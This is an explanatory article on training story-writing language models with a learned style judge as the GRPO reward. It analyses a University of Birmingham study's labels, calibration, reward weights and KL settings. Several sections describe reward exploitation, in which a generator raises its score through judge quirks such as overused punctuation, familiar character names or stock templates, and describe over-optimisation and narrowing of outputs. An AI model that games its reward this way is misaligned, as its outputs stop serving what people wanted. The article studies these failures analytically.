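# Learned style judges as rewards for creative writing, and how optimising them can produce repetition

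## Style judges, rewards and reinforcement learning for writing

A style judge is a model trained to score how closely two texts resemble each other in writing style. Given a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and a new story, it should return a high score if the story reads like Austen's prose and a low one if it does not. The score can serve as a measurement or as a reward for training a language model. When it is used as a reward, the language model writes many stories, the judge scores each of them, and training makes the model more likely to write stories like those that scored well.

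A model trained to raise a style judge's score can do so by repeating a few high-scoring patterns. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) at the University of Birmingham trained story-writing models with a style judge as the main reward. They warned that their small set of plots could encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings, but did not measure the repetition.

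### Writing without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and an update makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. For school mathematics, the reward function can be a short rule. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for a story, because two good stories with the same plot may not share a sentence.

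The usual solution is to learn the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to increase the reward model's score. A style judge is a reward model that assesses only style and gets its labels from a different source. It can learn from authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same author wrote two texts. Library catalogues already record who wrote what, so nobody has to pay readers for their opinions. However, these labels record only authorship, and two books by one author can share a subject and a period as well as a style.

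A style judge compares a story with a reference passage, an excerpt of the author's own text. A judge of general quality scores how good the story is, without a reference passage. A high score from one does not imply a high score from the other. For example, a dull story with no ending can match Hardy's sentences closely. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier work for conflating style and quality.

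A general-purpose language model can also grade stories without extra training, if it is given a rubric and the story and asked for a mark. The Birmingham group did this for narrative quality, on a scale of 1 to 9, alongside their style judge. A prompted grader could mark style too, but its standard for style would depend on the wording of the prompt and on the model's training data. A style judge's raw similarity can at least be calibrated, which means mapping it onto a scale fixed by known same-author and different-author pairs to give a style score between 0 and 1. With only nine possible marks, many stories will also tie, which is a problem because the training method described below works entirely on differences between scores.

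### From example texts to rewards

The generator is the language model being trained. Its training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from example texts to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After SFT on stories, the generator writes stories of roughly the right shape and length. But SFT works one token at a time and supplies only text to copy. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

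SFT comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already sometimes produces. If none of its stories sounds remotely like Dickens, there is little for training to reinforce.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the trainers save a frozen copy of the generator, the reference model. They then charge the generator for moving away from that copy. The charge is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training tries to maximise

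expected reward − β × KL(generator ‖ reference model)

where the coefficient β sets the price. To estimate the divergence, one samples a story from the generator, takes the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to that story, and subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to the same story.

Because the penalty is averaged over the generator's own stories, it discourages a loss of variety, but much less than it discourages text that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model opens its stories in ten equally likely ways. A generator that always uses one of the ten has a divergence of log 10, about 2.3, on that choice. If it instead always uses an opening that the reference model would write once in a million stories, the divergence is about 13.8.

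Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, say the penalty is meant to limit drift in the language, over-optimisation of the reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives another reason to keep the penalty when the reward is learned. A reward model is trained on outputs of the reference model, so its scores are accurate near those outputs and less reliable further away. A rule that checks final answers doesn't have this weakness, so the paper drops the penalty for its own maths runs.

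That argument only partly applies to a style judge. The judge is a learned model, so its scores can be wrong on unfamiliar text. But if it was trained on passages from novels rather than on the reference model's stories, staying close to the reference model does not guarantee that the judge's scores will be accurate.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to mathematics. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the generator.) A step begins with a prompt, for which the generator writes a group of G outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; the Birmingham group used 16 per prompt. The reward function scores every output. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the output's advantage:

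A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of output i. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule stops the update from moving a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each output's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same prompt. According to Lambert, this saves memory and avoids the second network, which has no settled best practice.

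Every token in a story receives the same advantage. If a story scores well because of its dialogue, the update also makes its opening sentence more likely, even if the opening contributed nothing to the score. The formula also has no term for similarity between outputs, so two stories with the same score get the same advantage even if one is nearly a copy of the other.

If four stories written for one prompt score 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, their mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.112.

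| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.15 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

The update pushes the probability of A up strongly and B up slightly, and pushes C and D down by the same amounts. Story C loses probability only because its score of 0.60 is below the group's mean. In a group with a mean of 0.40, the same score would have given it a positive advantage. If all four stories had scored the same, the numerator of every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal.

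The exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The figures above come from dividing the sum of the squared deviations by four. Software that divides by three gets a standard deviation of 0.129 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39, but the order of the stories stays the same.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example are then the values in the third column, +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. If the gaps between the stories' scores were ten times smaller, so that they scored 0.665, 0.655, 0.645 and 0.635, standard GRPO would still produce the same advantages, up to ±1.34, because the division rescales any spread to the same size. Under Dr. GRPO, the largest advantage would fall to 0.015.

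In mathematics, the objection to the division is that it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. With a style judge, there is arguably a more basic worry that a gap of 0.01 between two stories may be noise, which the division turns into a full-sized training signal. But Lambert notes that dropping the division gives less weight to groups in which only one or two samples succeed, and those can be the most useful groups to learn from.

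Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each output. That division penalises each token less in a long bad answer than in a short one, so it can encourage rambling. This effect probably matters less for stories when the prompt fixes their length.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists removing the KL penalty as a third change in the published method. Liu and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO loss but kept a small penalty, with coefficient β, which is reasonable when the reward comes from a learned judge. However, GRPO normally adds its penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from each output's reward, and Shah and colleagues show that the usual estimator gives a biased gradient when used this way. Training with it stayed stable in their maths experiments, but it does not optimise exactly the objective written above.

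### Over-optimisation, exploitation and narrowing

A style score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of a gold reward. The gold reward is a better measure of quality, such as careful readers' judgement of whether a story works in Austen's style, but it is too slow or expensive to obtain at every training step. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the proxy reward after the gold reward has stopped rising or begun to fall.

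Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised generator can keep earning higher scores on new prompts even though the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Lambert illustrates the problem with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The comparison is useful, but the second reward model is also a proxy, so it cannot reveal flaws that the two share.

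Reward exploitation occurs when a generator raises its score through features that the judge favours but its designers did not intend to reward. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that help nobody, and rare tokens that a model repeats because an artefact of reward-model training gives them high scores.

Exploitation often leads to over-optimisation, but each can occur alone. A generator might get some of its reward from a quirk of the judge while its stories are still improving overall. Or its sentences might become more like Austen's, just as the designers intended, while its plots become incoherent. Readers would like these stories less, even though the generator had not exploited the judge.

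Narrowing is a loss of variety across a generator's outputs. Researchers call severe narrowing mode collapse. In a narrowed set of stories, the same openings, phrases, plot steps or sentence patterns recur more often than the prompts call for. Narrowing can only be detected by comparing stories, and every story in the set may be good.

A model's outputs can narrow even when the judge is accurate. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. *DeepSeekMath* drew repeated samples from a model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the share of problems on which a majority vote over the samples gave the right answer, but not the share on which at least one sample was right. The model more reliably produced answers it could already reach. A generator concentrating on fewer outputs would give the same result. But the experiment did not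 measure how varied the solutions were, and the reward came from a learned model, though one trained on labels based on correctness.

The blog post *GRPO Judge Experiments*, by kalomaze, gives anecdotal support for the same conclusion. Kalomaze trained models to tell which of two texts another language model had altered. Although every item had a known answer, the highest-reward outputs followed a template and used "Additionally" as a stock phrase. The reward included bonuses for format and length, which may explain part of the template, and the post does not report how common the template was. The models were also learning to judge texts, not to write stories.

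A generator can also exploit a judge without its writing becoming less varied. If a style judge overrates semicolons, a generator could fill a thousand different stories with them and collect the extra reward each time, while its plots and openings stay as varied as before. Correcting the judge would remove the incentive for semicolons, but it might not stop a generator from repeating one good opening, because that opening deserves its score.

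## Training and calibrating the style judge

Liu and colleagues' style judge is a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The raw similarity of two passages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. An off-the-shelf embedding model gives high similarity to passages with similar meanings, so it needs further training to give high scores to passages by the same author and low scores to passages by different authors.

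The study has two versions, from December 2025 and February 2026, and the group rebuilt the judge between them. The versions differ in their training data, the embedding models they start from, and how they turn similarity into a score or a reward.

### Graded pairs from altered novels

Both versions use fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The first corpus had 161 books by 84 authors, most of them American, under three subject headings. The revised corpus has 978 books by 489 authors under four. The group restricted the subjects so that the judge could rely less on genre to tell authors apart.

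Authorship records supply only two labels, same author and different authors. But a generator's early stories will be partial imitations, and a judge trained only on those two labels may score nearly all of them as failures. Liu and colleagues therefore created intermediate grades by removing a set share of the sentences from a passage and having a language model write replacements. The share removed is the masking ratio, r, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the revised version. At a ratio of 0.3, 70% of the author's sentences remain.

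The first version turned the ratios into labels with three rules:

| Pair of passages | Label |
|---|---|
| An original and a refilled passage, same author, different books | 1 − r |
| Two refilled passages, same author, different books | 1 minus the difference between their ratios |
| Two refilled passages, different authors | 0 |

Suppose two passages by one author have ratios of 0.2 and 0.4, so 80% of the author's own sentences survive in one and 60% in the other. When each is paired with an original passage from another of the author's books, the labels are 0.8 and 0.6. When they are paired with each other, the label is 1 minus the difference between their ratios, or 0.8. Under this rule, two refilled passages that both have a ratio of 0.8 get a label of 1.0, even though the language model wrote most of both. The revised version gives the 0.2 and 0.4 pair a label of 0.65, rounded to 0.7,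 which is closer to the share of the author's own sentences that survives.

All these labels are accurate only if style fades in proportion to the number of replaced sentences, which may not be true. A language model given the surrounding text will imitate some of its style, and one line of dialect can carry more of Twain's voice than ten lines of plain description.

The revised version has about 100,000 graded pairs, and no author appears in both the training and the test data. The first version had 65,000 training pairs and only kept the test passages themselves out of training. Separating the authors means the judge has to recognise that two passages share an author it has never seen, and cannot do well by memorising what particular authors write about.

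### Choosing the judge

The group compared several embedding models by the gap between their average similarity for same-author pairs and for different-author pairs. In the revised version, GTE-large, a general-purpose model, had the largest gap. According to the main text, fine-tuning raised its gap from 0.057 to 0.406.

The appendix does not support those figures. It lists average similarities for passages of six lengths, from 500 to 3,000 words. Averaged across the six lengths, the fine-tuned GTE-large gives a similarity of 0.356 for different authors and 0.641 for the same author, a gap of 0.285. The corresponding gap before fine-tuning is about 0.020.

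The discrepancy is larger for BGE-M3, another candidate. After fine-tuning, its averages in the main text are 0.371 for different authors and 0.656 for the same author, but the appendix lists 0.621 and 0.748 at 1,500 words. Passage length can't explain this, because BGE-M3's different-author figure stays between 0.60 and 0.63 from 1,000 to 3,000 words. The 500-word figure would have to be strongly negative to bring the average down to 0.371.

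It is unclear which set of numbers is right. GTE-large has the widest gap in both, so the choice of judge doesn't depend on the answer, but the separation may be much weaker than the headline figure. At 1,500 words, the appendix gap is 0.315 and the standard deviations are about 0.16, so the two averages are about two standard deviations apart. If the scores were normally distributed, a random same-author pair would outscore a random different-author pair roughly nine times in ten. That is useful for ranking many texts, but still leaves many errors on individual stories.

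The first version reported much cleaner results. For all five fine-tuned models, the middle halves of the two distributions did not overlap. Liu and colleagues called this perfect separation, but that is too strong, because the rest of each distribution could still overlap. The first version also gives the average gap after fine-tuning as 0.440 in the text, while the five gaps in its table average 0.500. Separation could have fallen between the versions because unseen authors are harder to judge, but the corpus, labels and base models also changed.

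Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, as an authorship classifier. It quickly fitted the training data but failed on unfamiliar examples in a test with obfuscated text. They took this as a reason to stay with small embedding models.

### Turning similarity into a score

A raw similarity of 0.5 means little on its own. For the fine-tuned GTE-large it lies between the two averages, but for BGE-M3 it is below the average for different authors. The revised version therefore calibrates the scores it reports:

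style score = (s − L) / (U − L), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here s is the raw similarity, the lower anchor L is the 25th percentile of different-author pairs, and the upper anchor U is the 75th percentile of same-author pairs. For GTE-large at 1,500 words, the appendix gives L = 0.226 and U = 0.816, so a raw similarity of 0.5 becomes a style score of 0.46. The average different-author pair scores 0.21. The average same-author pair scores 0.74, which is the reference point for comparing a generated story with genuine text.

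By construction, a quarter of the same-author pairs score 1 and a quarter of the different-author pairs score 0. Between those scores, the two groups overlap considerably. A quarter of the different-author pairs score above 0.45, so a story with that score is not clearly closer to the target author than another novelist's prose is.

The table mismatch affects this scale too. The anchors are 0.73 apart in the main text but at most 0.59 apart in the appendix. A raw gain of 0.1 therefore adds 0.14 to the style score with the main text's figure and 0.17 with the appendix's.

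In the abstract of the revised version, Liu and colleagues describe the reward as calibrated, but their method trains on raw similarity and calibrates only the reported scores. Between the anchors, the calibration formula only shifts and stretches the scale, so using it in training would not change which story in a group scores best. It would, however, give style more weight relative to any other component of the reward.

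The first version did calibrate its reward, using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends:

x = 6 × (s − (D + A) / 2) / (A − D)

style reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), limited to the range from 0.05 to 0.95

D is the average similarity of different-author pairs, and A is the average for same-author pairs. A story whose similarity s is halfway between D and A gets a reward of 0.5. The sigmoid gives 0.047 at s = D, where x is −3, and 0.953 at s = A, where x is 3. The reward is limited to the range 0.05 to 0.95, so it changes only between the two averages.

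If every story in a group is less similar to the reference passage than D, they all get 0.05 and the style reward gives the generator nothing to learn from. The flat part at the top is arguably an advantage, because a story that is already as close to the reference passage as the author's other books are on average gains nothing by getting closer. The revised version uses raw similarity, which has no such ceiling, so a generator can keep earning reward by making its stories more similar to the reference passage than most genuine passages by the same author are.

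### Strict and smooth judges

The judge that separates authors best may not be the best one to train with. In the first version, a fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa model had the widest gap between same-author and different-author scores, which averaged 0.73 and 0.05 at 1,500 words. The group rejected it because rewards in pilot runs rarely passed 0.2, and instead used a fine-tuned MPNet model with a slightly smaller gap.

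If a strict judge scores all sixteen stories in a group near the bottom of the scale, the differences between their scores are small, and Dr. GRPO does not enlarge them. A smoother judge would score a half-successful imitation noticeably higher than a failed one. But it would also give partial credit to text that a strict judge would reject, and some of that credit may be for things other than the author's style.

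Liu and colleagues explain their choice of MPNet by saying that it spreads its different-author scores more widely, but their appendix does not show this. At 1,500 words, the standard deviation of those scores is 0.122 for MPNet and 0.126 for the rejected model. It is 0.231 for the fine-tuned version of StyleDistance, an embedding model designed to represent style. That model still had a gap of 0.57, so it looks like the better candidate by the group's own criterion. The pilot runs support the choice more convincingly than this explanation does, although the group does not report how many it ran.

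The labels may also have contributed to the low rewards. A generator's story is entirely machine-written, and the most similar texts in the first version's same-author training pairs were passages with a masking ratio of 0.8, which had a label of 0.2 when paired with an original. A judge that had learned these labels well would have had little reason to score a generated story much above 0.2.

### Style or topic

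Besides style, a high score from the judge could reflect a shared topic, vocabulary typical of a period or setting, or the presence or absence of habits of the language model that refilled the sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lexical and semantic matching may affect the score.

Topic is the best-studied of these problems because it affects every model trained on authorship labels. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) built a verifier for fan fiction that was meant to fail. It ignored the most frequent words, such as "the" and "are", and compared only the rest, which mostly carry content. The training and test stories drew on different source works, so a verifier relying on topic should have done poorly, but this one reached an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a random same-author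 pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, and guessing gives 0.5.) LUAR, a neural model designed to recognise authors, reached 0.964 on the same data.

Part of the reason is topic leakage, Sawatphol and colleagues' term for similar content appearing under different topic labels. An ordinary split can put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data. But the AUC of 0.95 was measured on topics chosen to be dissimilar, and it was only slightly higher, at 0.961, with randomly chosen topics. So most of the verifier's success remained after the near-duplicates were removed. Some of that success may reflect style, since a preference for "parlour" over "sitting room" is a matter of word choice as well as subject.

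There is also good evidence that authorship training teaches style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) tested models that search a pool of texts for others by the same author. Nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs made up nearly half of all the words, but hiding them during training usually changed the models' search results only a little.

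They then reworded the search texts with a paraphrasing model, which roughly preserves meaning but changes style. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a text by the right author always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The authorship models' score fell from 0.263 to 0.026 on Reddit comments and from 0.266 to 0.025 on Amazon reviews. The score of an embedding model that mainly represents meaning fell much less, so the authorship models were clearly using the wording.

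The result was weakest on fiction, the kind of text a story judge has to score. On fan fiction the measure fell only from 0.325 to 0.139, so the model kept over 40% of its score after the rewording, compared with about 10% on Reddit. The paraphraser may have changed the fiction less, but names are a likely cause. About 35% of the nouns in the fan fiction were proper nouns, against 22% on Reddit, and a model that never saw proper nouns in training did better on all three kinds of text. The Birmingham method removes whole sentences, so the judge can still use the names in the sentences that remain.

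Some features of the Birmingham data reduce the risk. Same-author pairs come from different books, which rarely share characters, though Huckleberry Finn and Tom Sawyer appear in each other's. In the test of untrained models, four general-purpose embedding models, which are good at detecting similar meanings, barely distinguished same-author from different-author pairs in the first version, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.015. General similarity of subject is therefore not enough to identify authors in that corpus.

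However, the judge could have learned narrower cues during fine-tuning that have little effect on general similarity, such as place names, military ranks or the vocabulary of a trade. Using different authors for training and testing doesn't remove these cues. If an unseen author wrote two sea stories, the judge could match them because both mention ships.

A more direct remedy is to control the content of the training pairs. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, compared ways of doing this and found that controlling for conversation worked better than controlling for the broader domain. When two people are discussing the same thing, the topic is less useful for telling which of them wrote a comment. Novels have no exact equivalent, but different authors' descriptions of similar scenes would come close.

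*StyleDistance* (2024) goes further by training an embedding model of the same name on near-exact paraphrases that a language model wrote to differ in chosen features of style. The method covers only the features someone chose to vary, which may not be the ones that distinguish novelists. Before fine-tuning, the StyleDistance model did no better than the general-purpose models on the Birmingham pairs, with averages of 0.881 for different authors and 0.891 for the same author.

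In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark that compares 40 models on 96 datasets, style embeddings that also represent meaning did best at authorship tasks in which author and topic are correlated, but embeddings built to ignore content did best once those topic cues were removed. The Birmingham group chose its judge for a wide gap between same-author and different-author pairs, a criterion that could favour a model that makes better use of topic.

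In *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of research up to September 2026, Haining Wang (2026) argues that whether a feature of writing is independent of topic depends on how a model encodes and compares it, and on the test. Even a classifier based on three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% accuracy when researchers swapped the training and test domains. Wang recommends testing with the same authors in several genres, different authors in one conversation, and parallel texts with the same content. A large gap on pairs of novels does not replace these tests.

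### Habits of the refilling model

The refilled sentences give the judge another possible shortcut. When the first version paired an original with refilled passages from the same author's other books, the author stayed the same and the label fell only because there was more machine-written text. The judge could partly predict the label by detecting the refilling model's typical phrases and rhythms. A generator could then earn a higher score by avoiding them, without writing any more like Austen.

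The labels for pairs of refilled passages partly encourage the opposite effect. Two passages by one author with the same masking ratio got a label of 1.0 however much machine-written text they contained, so in those pairs the refilling model's shared habits were associated with a high score. The test set contained only original passages, so it could not show which effect was stronger or whether either mattered. During reinforcement learning, however, every story the judge scores is machine-written.

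One way to prepare a judge for this is to train it on failed imitations. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model that compares responses with samples of a person's writing. The preferred examples were other texts by the same person, or copies of the samples with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected examples included texts by other people, loosely related machine-written responses, and a language model's attempts to copy the person's style. The study also used different authors for training and testing, and held back whole genres, such as blogs and interviews, for a further test.

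When it supplies the reward, the judge has to score complete stories by a model trying to write like Dickens, but the Birmingham training pairs include none. Even if they were added, the judge could still learn to recognise machine-written text instead of judging style. In the data of Li and colleagues, the preferred texts are largely human writing and many of the rejected ones come from a language model, so a reward model could get those pairs right in the same way. A better set of pairs would include good and bad imitations by the same language model, with readers deciding which is closer to the author.

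## Setting the reward and running the training

For the revised version of their study, Liu and colleagues trained four generators, one each for Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. Each has 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. After SFT, each generator wrote 16 stories per prompt, and GRPO training used the reward

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

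Style is the judge's raw similarity score for the story and a reference passage. Content is a prompted language model's score for narrative quality, from 1 to 9, rescaled to a maximum of 1. Completeness depends on whether the story is finished. The first version had the same three weights, but it covered only Twain, used a different judge and scored content from 1 to 4.

### What the weights buy

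In a weighted sum, a gain in one part offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. In the revised version, a story that gains 0.1 in raw style similarity gains 0.06 in reward. Losing a fifth of the content scale, or a little under two of the nine points, cancels that gain. So if a generator makes its sentences somewhat more like Hardy's, the plot can drop from a 7 to nearly a 5 without lowering the reward.

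A gain of 0.1 is about a third of the difference between two averages in the appendix, one for 1,500-word passages by different authors and one for passages of the same length by the same author. A story that gained the full difference would earn 0.19 more reward, enough to offset a loss of more than five content points.

These rates are nominal because GRPO uses only the differences between stories in a group, so a component has no effect if every story in the group gets the same mark for it. In the first version, all ten of the trained model's test stories got 3 out of 4 for content. If content marks were as uniform within the training groups, the content component would have had almost no influence on the updates.

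The spread of the first version's test scores supports this. The style reward had a standard deviation of 0.336, or 0.202 after multiplying by its weight. The total reward had a standard deviation of 0.203, so nearly all of the variation came from style. Those ten stories answered ten different prompts, and the spread within a training group might be different. But Liu and colleagues also report that their content grader, a 7-billion-parameter model called OpenChat, gave weak or unstable signals. A nine-point scale should at least produce fewer ties.

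The first version's instructions to the grader included rules against gaming. A story got the lowest mark if it contained stray chat-formatting words, comments about its own score, repetitive or nonsensical text, or the name of a character from classic literature such as Tom Sawyer. The rule about names matters because a style judge may reward a familiar name. However, a fall from 3 to 1 lowers the total reward by only 0.15, which an increase of 0.25 in the style reward offsets. The rule about repetition is limited because the grader reads one story at a time, so it can detect a paragraph that repeats within a story but not an opening shared by a hundred stories.

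The revised version has a much stricter rule for endings. A story that doesn't finish with the line THE END gets zero for both content and completeness. A story that would otherwise have a content mark of 7 would lose about a third of a point of reward, and its raw style similarity would have to rise by more than 0.5 to compensate.

A rule in the reward requires this repeated structure. It is harmless and lets the training code easily detect unfinished stories. But anyone measuring repetition in these stories should delete the line first, because even completely different stories would otherwise share their last two words.

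### Fifty plots

The revised version used 50 plots and kept 10 for testing. Each author had 1,800 training prompts and 200 test prompts. With an average of 45 prompts per training plot and 16 samples per prompt, the generator wrote about 720 stories for each plot in one pass through the data. The 200 test prompts average 20 per plot, so they are a weaker test of performance on new plots than 200 separate plots would be.

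The first version repeated its plots even more. Liu and colleagues cut *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* into 1,500-word passages and paired them with 50 plots, such as one about a lighthouse keeper in a storm. This gave 4,450 pairs, or 89 per plot, and about 1,400 sampled stories per plot.

The prompts in that version asked for a story in Twain's style, with a first-person narrator and vernacular speech, but did not include the reference passage. The generator could not adapt a story to the passage the judge would compare it with, so it could only learn what scored well against Twain's passages on average. Pairing the same prompt with different reference passages varies the scoring, but not what the generator is asked to write.

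Some sameness may have been present before reinforcement learning began, though nobody has checked. For the first version's SFT data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 800 stories for each of the 50 plots, then graded them. Its prompt required each story to open with action, dialogue or a vivid scene, and never with exposition or the weather. Forty thousand stories written by one model under the same instructions could easily share a few kinds of opening, and a generator fine-tuned on them would learn to reproduce those openings. The KL penalty would then keep the generator close to a reference model whose output was already fairly narrow.

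In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that GRPO's use of groups naturally encourages exploration and diverse output. Sampling sixteen stories does produce more candidates, but the update then favours whichever stories scored best. In the revised version, they list "repeated high-reward structures (e.g., similar openings)" among the risks and attribute them to the small set of plots. That explanation is plausible, but they report no measure of repetition in either version, so it is unknown how often the openings recur or whether a larger set of plots would help.

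### The KL penalty

The two versions reached very different conclusions about β. In the first, Liu and colleagues began with values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Lower values gave higher rewards but less stable training, with larger spikes in the divergence from the reference model. Below 0.04, they found that the generator exploited the reward model and the quality of its stories became unstable.

They still chose 0.035 for the final run. They had also lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and limited the size of the gradients, which may have made the lower value safe. They do not describe the exploitation or say whether it appeared before or after these changes.

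In the revised version, the best value was 0.0005, 70 times smaller than 0.035, and larger values were unstable. The direction of the problem had also reversed.

The β values cannot be compared directly, because β sets a penalty in units of reward and the group had changed the reward. The first version passed similarity through a sigmoid. With the MPNet judge's averages at 1,500 words, a 0.1 increase in raw similarity added about 0.23 to the style reward in the middle of the curve, but about 0.06 just above the different-author average. In the revised version, a 0.1 increase always adds 0.1. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these differences in scale directly affect the update.

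A roughly twofold change in scale cannot explain a 70-fold difference in β. The judge, the content grader, the training prompts and the SFT data had also changed, and the published runs do not separate their effects.

One possible reason for the instability at larger values is the way GRPO estimates the divergence. For each token, the usual estimate is

ρ − log ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the generator's. If training has made a token a thousand times less likely than it was and the generator happens to sample it anyway, the estimate for that token is about 992. Multiplied by 0.035, this is a charge of almost 35, when the reward for a whole story is at most 1. With β at 0.0005 the charge is about 0.5. Rare tokens of this kind could disrupt training when β is large, although neither version of the study tested this explanation.

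The choice of β also determines how much the penalty can do to preserve variety. Take the earlier example of a reference model with ten equally likely openings, and treat the penalty as an exact charge on divergence:

| Change in the generator | Divergence | Cost at β = 0.035 | Cost at β = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses one of the ten openings | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.0012 |
| Always uses a one-in-a-million opening | 13.8 | 0.48 | 0.0069 |

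At the revised version's value of 0.0005, a gain of 0.002 in raw style similarity is enough to offset the penalty for using a single opening, and a gain of about 0.012 is enough for the very unusual opening. At 0.035, the corresponding gains in the first version's style reward are about 0.13 and 0.8. These figures are calculated, not observed in the generators' behaviour, but they suggest that the revised version's penalty would do almost nothing to stop a generator from settling on one opening. The small value may well be right for stable training and still fail to keep the stories varied.

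### High scores from a single judge

On the test prompts, the four generators had these average style scores:

| Author | Style score |
|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 |
| Twain | 0.962 |
| Hardy | 0.819 |
| Dickens | 0.807 |

The strongest baseline was GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about fifteen times as many parameters.

The first version gave much weaker evidence that the training raises the score. Its Twain model averaged 0.628 on ten stories, compared with 0.510 for GPT-4o. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.12 for that difference, as large as the difference itself. The ten prompts also came from the dataset the group had built for training. The revised version used many more test stories, with unseen plots. But 0.628 and 0.962 come from different judges with different scales, so the gap between them does not measure how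 much the method improved.

All four revised scores are above 0.74, the average for two genuine passages by one author, based on the appendix's figures. The judge rates the machine-written Austen stories as closer to Austen than most pairs of passages from different books by the same novelist are to each other.

This could be innocent, because the 0.74 is an average over many authors and Austen's novels may resemble each other more than most authors' books do. Comparing each generator with its own author's other books would settle that. Alternatively, the generators may have learned to concentrate whatever raises the judge's score, as a parodist does. Training would encourage this because the raw-similarity reward has no ceiling.

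These results also depend on a single judge, which filtered the SFT stories, supplied the style reward and scored the test. If the judge slightly overrates dialect spelling, the filter selects stories with more of it, reinforcement learning adds more again, and the test counts the result as better style. Testing on unseen plots cannot reveal the error, because the judge would make the same mistake on those.

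The comparison with GPT-oss-120B has the same weakness, because the 8-billion-parameter models had been optimised for this judge's scores and the baseline had not. The results do show that GRPO can greatly raise a small generator's score from a style judge, and that the increase carries over to new plots. Testing whether the stories read more like Austen would require a different judge or human readers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of the paper that they had no human feedback.

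### Multiplying style and meaning

A weighted sum allows a high style score to compensate for a very poor plot. Multiplying the components makes this harder. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, used a product of this kind for a related task, rewriting an existing text in another author's style without changing its meaning:

reward = √(style × meaning)

The score is the geometric mean of a style measure and a meaning measure, which both run from 0 to 1. The style measure, called Toward, is how far the rewrite has moved from the original text's style to the target author's, as a fraction of the possible distance. The meaning measure estimates whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other.

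If one rewrite scores 0.5 for both style and meaning, and another scores 0.9 for style and 0.1 for meaning, an equally weighted average is 0.5 for both. The geometric mean is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With the geometric mean, a rewrite that scores 0 for meaning gets a reward of 0, whatever its style score.

The geometric mean still lets a gain in style offset a loss in meaning. The size of the offset depends on the current scores, because the mean responds to proportional changes. AuthorMix's averages were 0.16 for style and 0.83 for meaning. At those scores, a gain of 0.01 in style offsets a loss of about 0.05 in meaning, which favours style more than the Birmingham group's reward does. The geometric mean protects meaning strongly only when the meaning score is already low.

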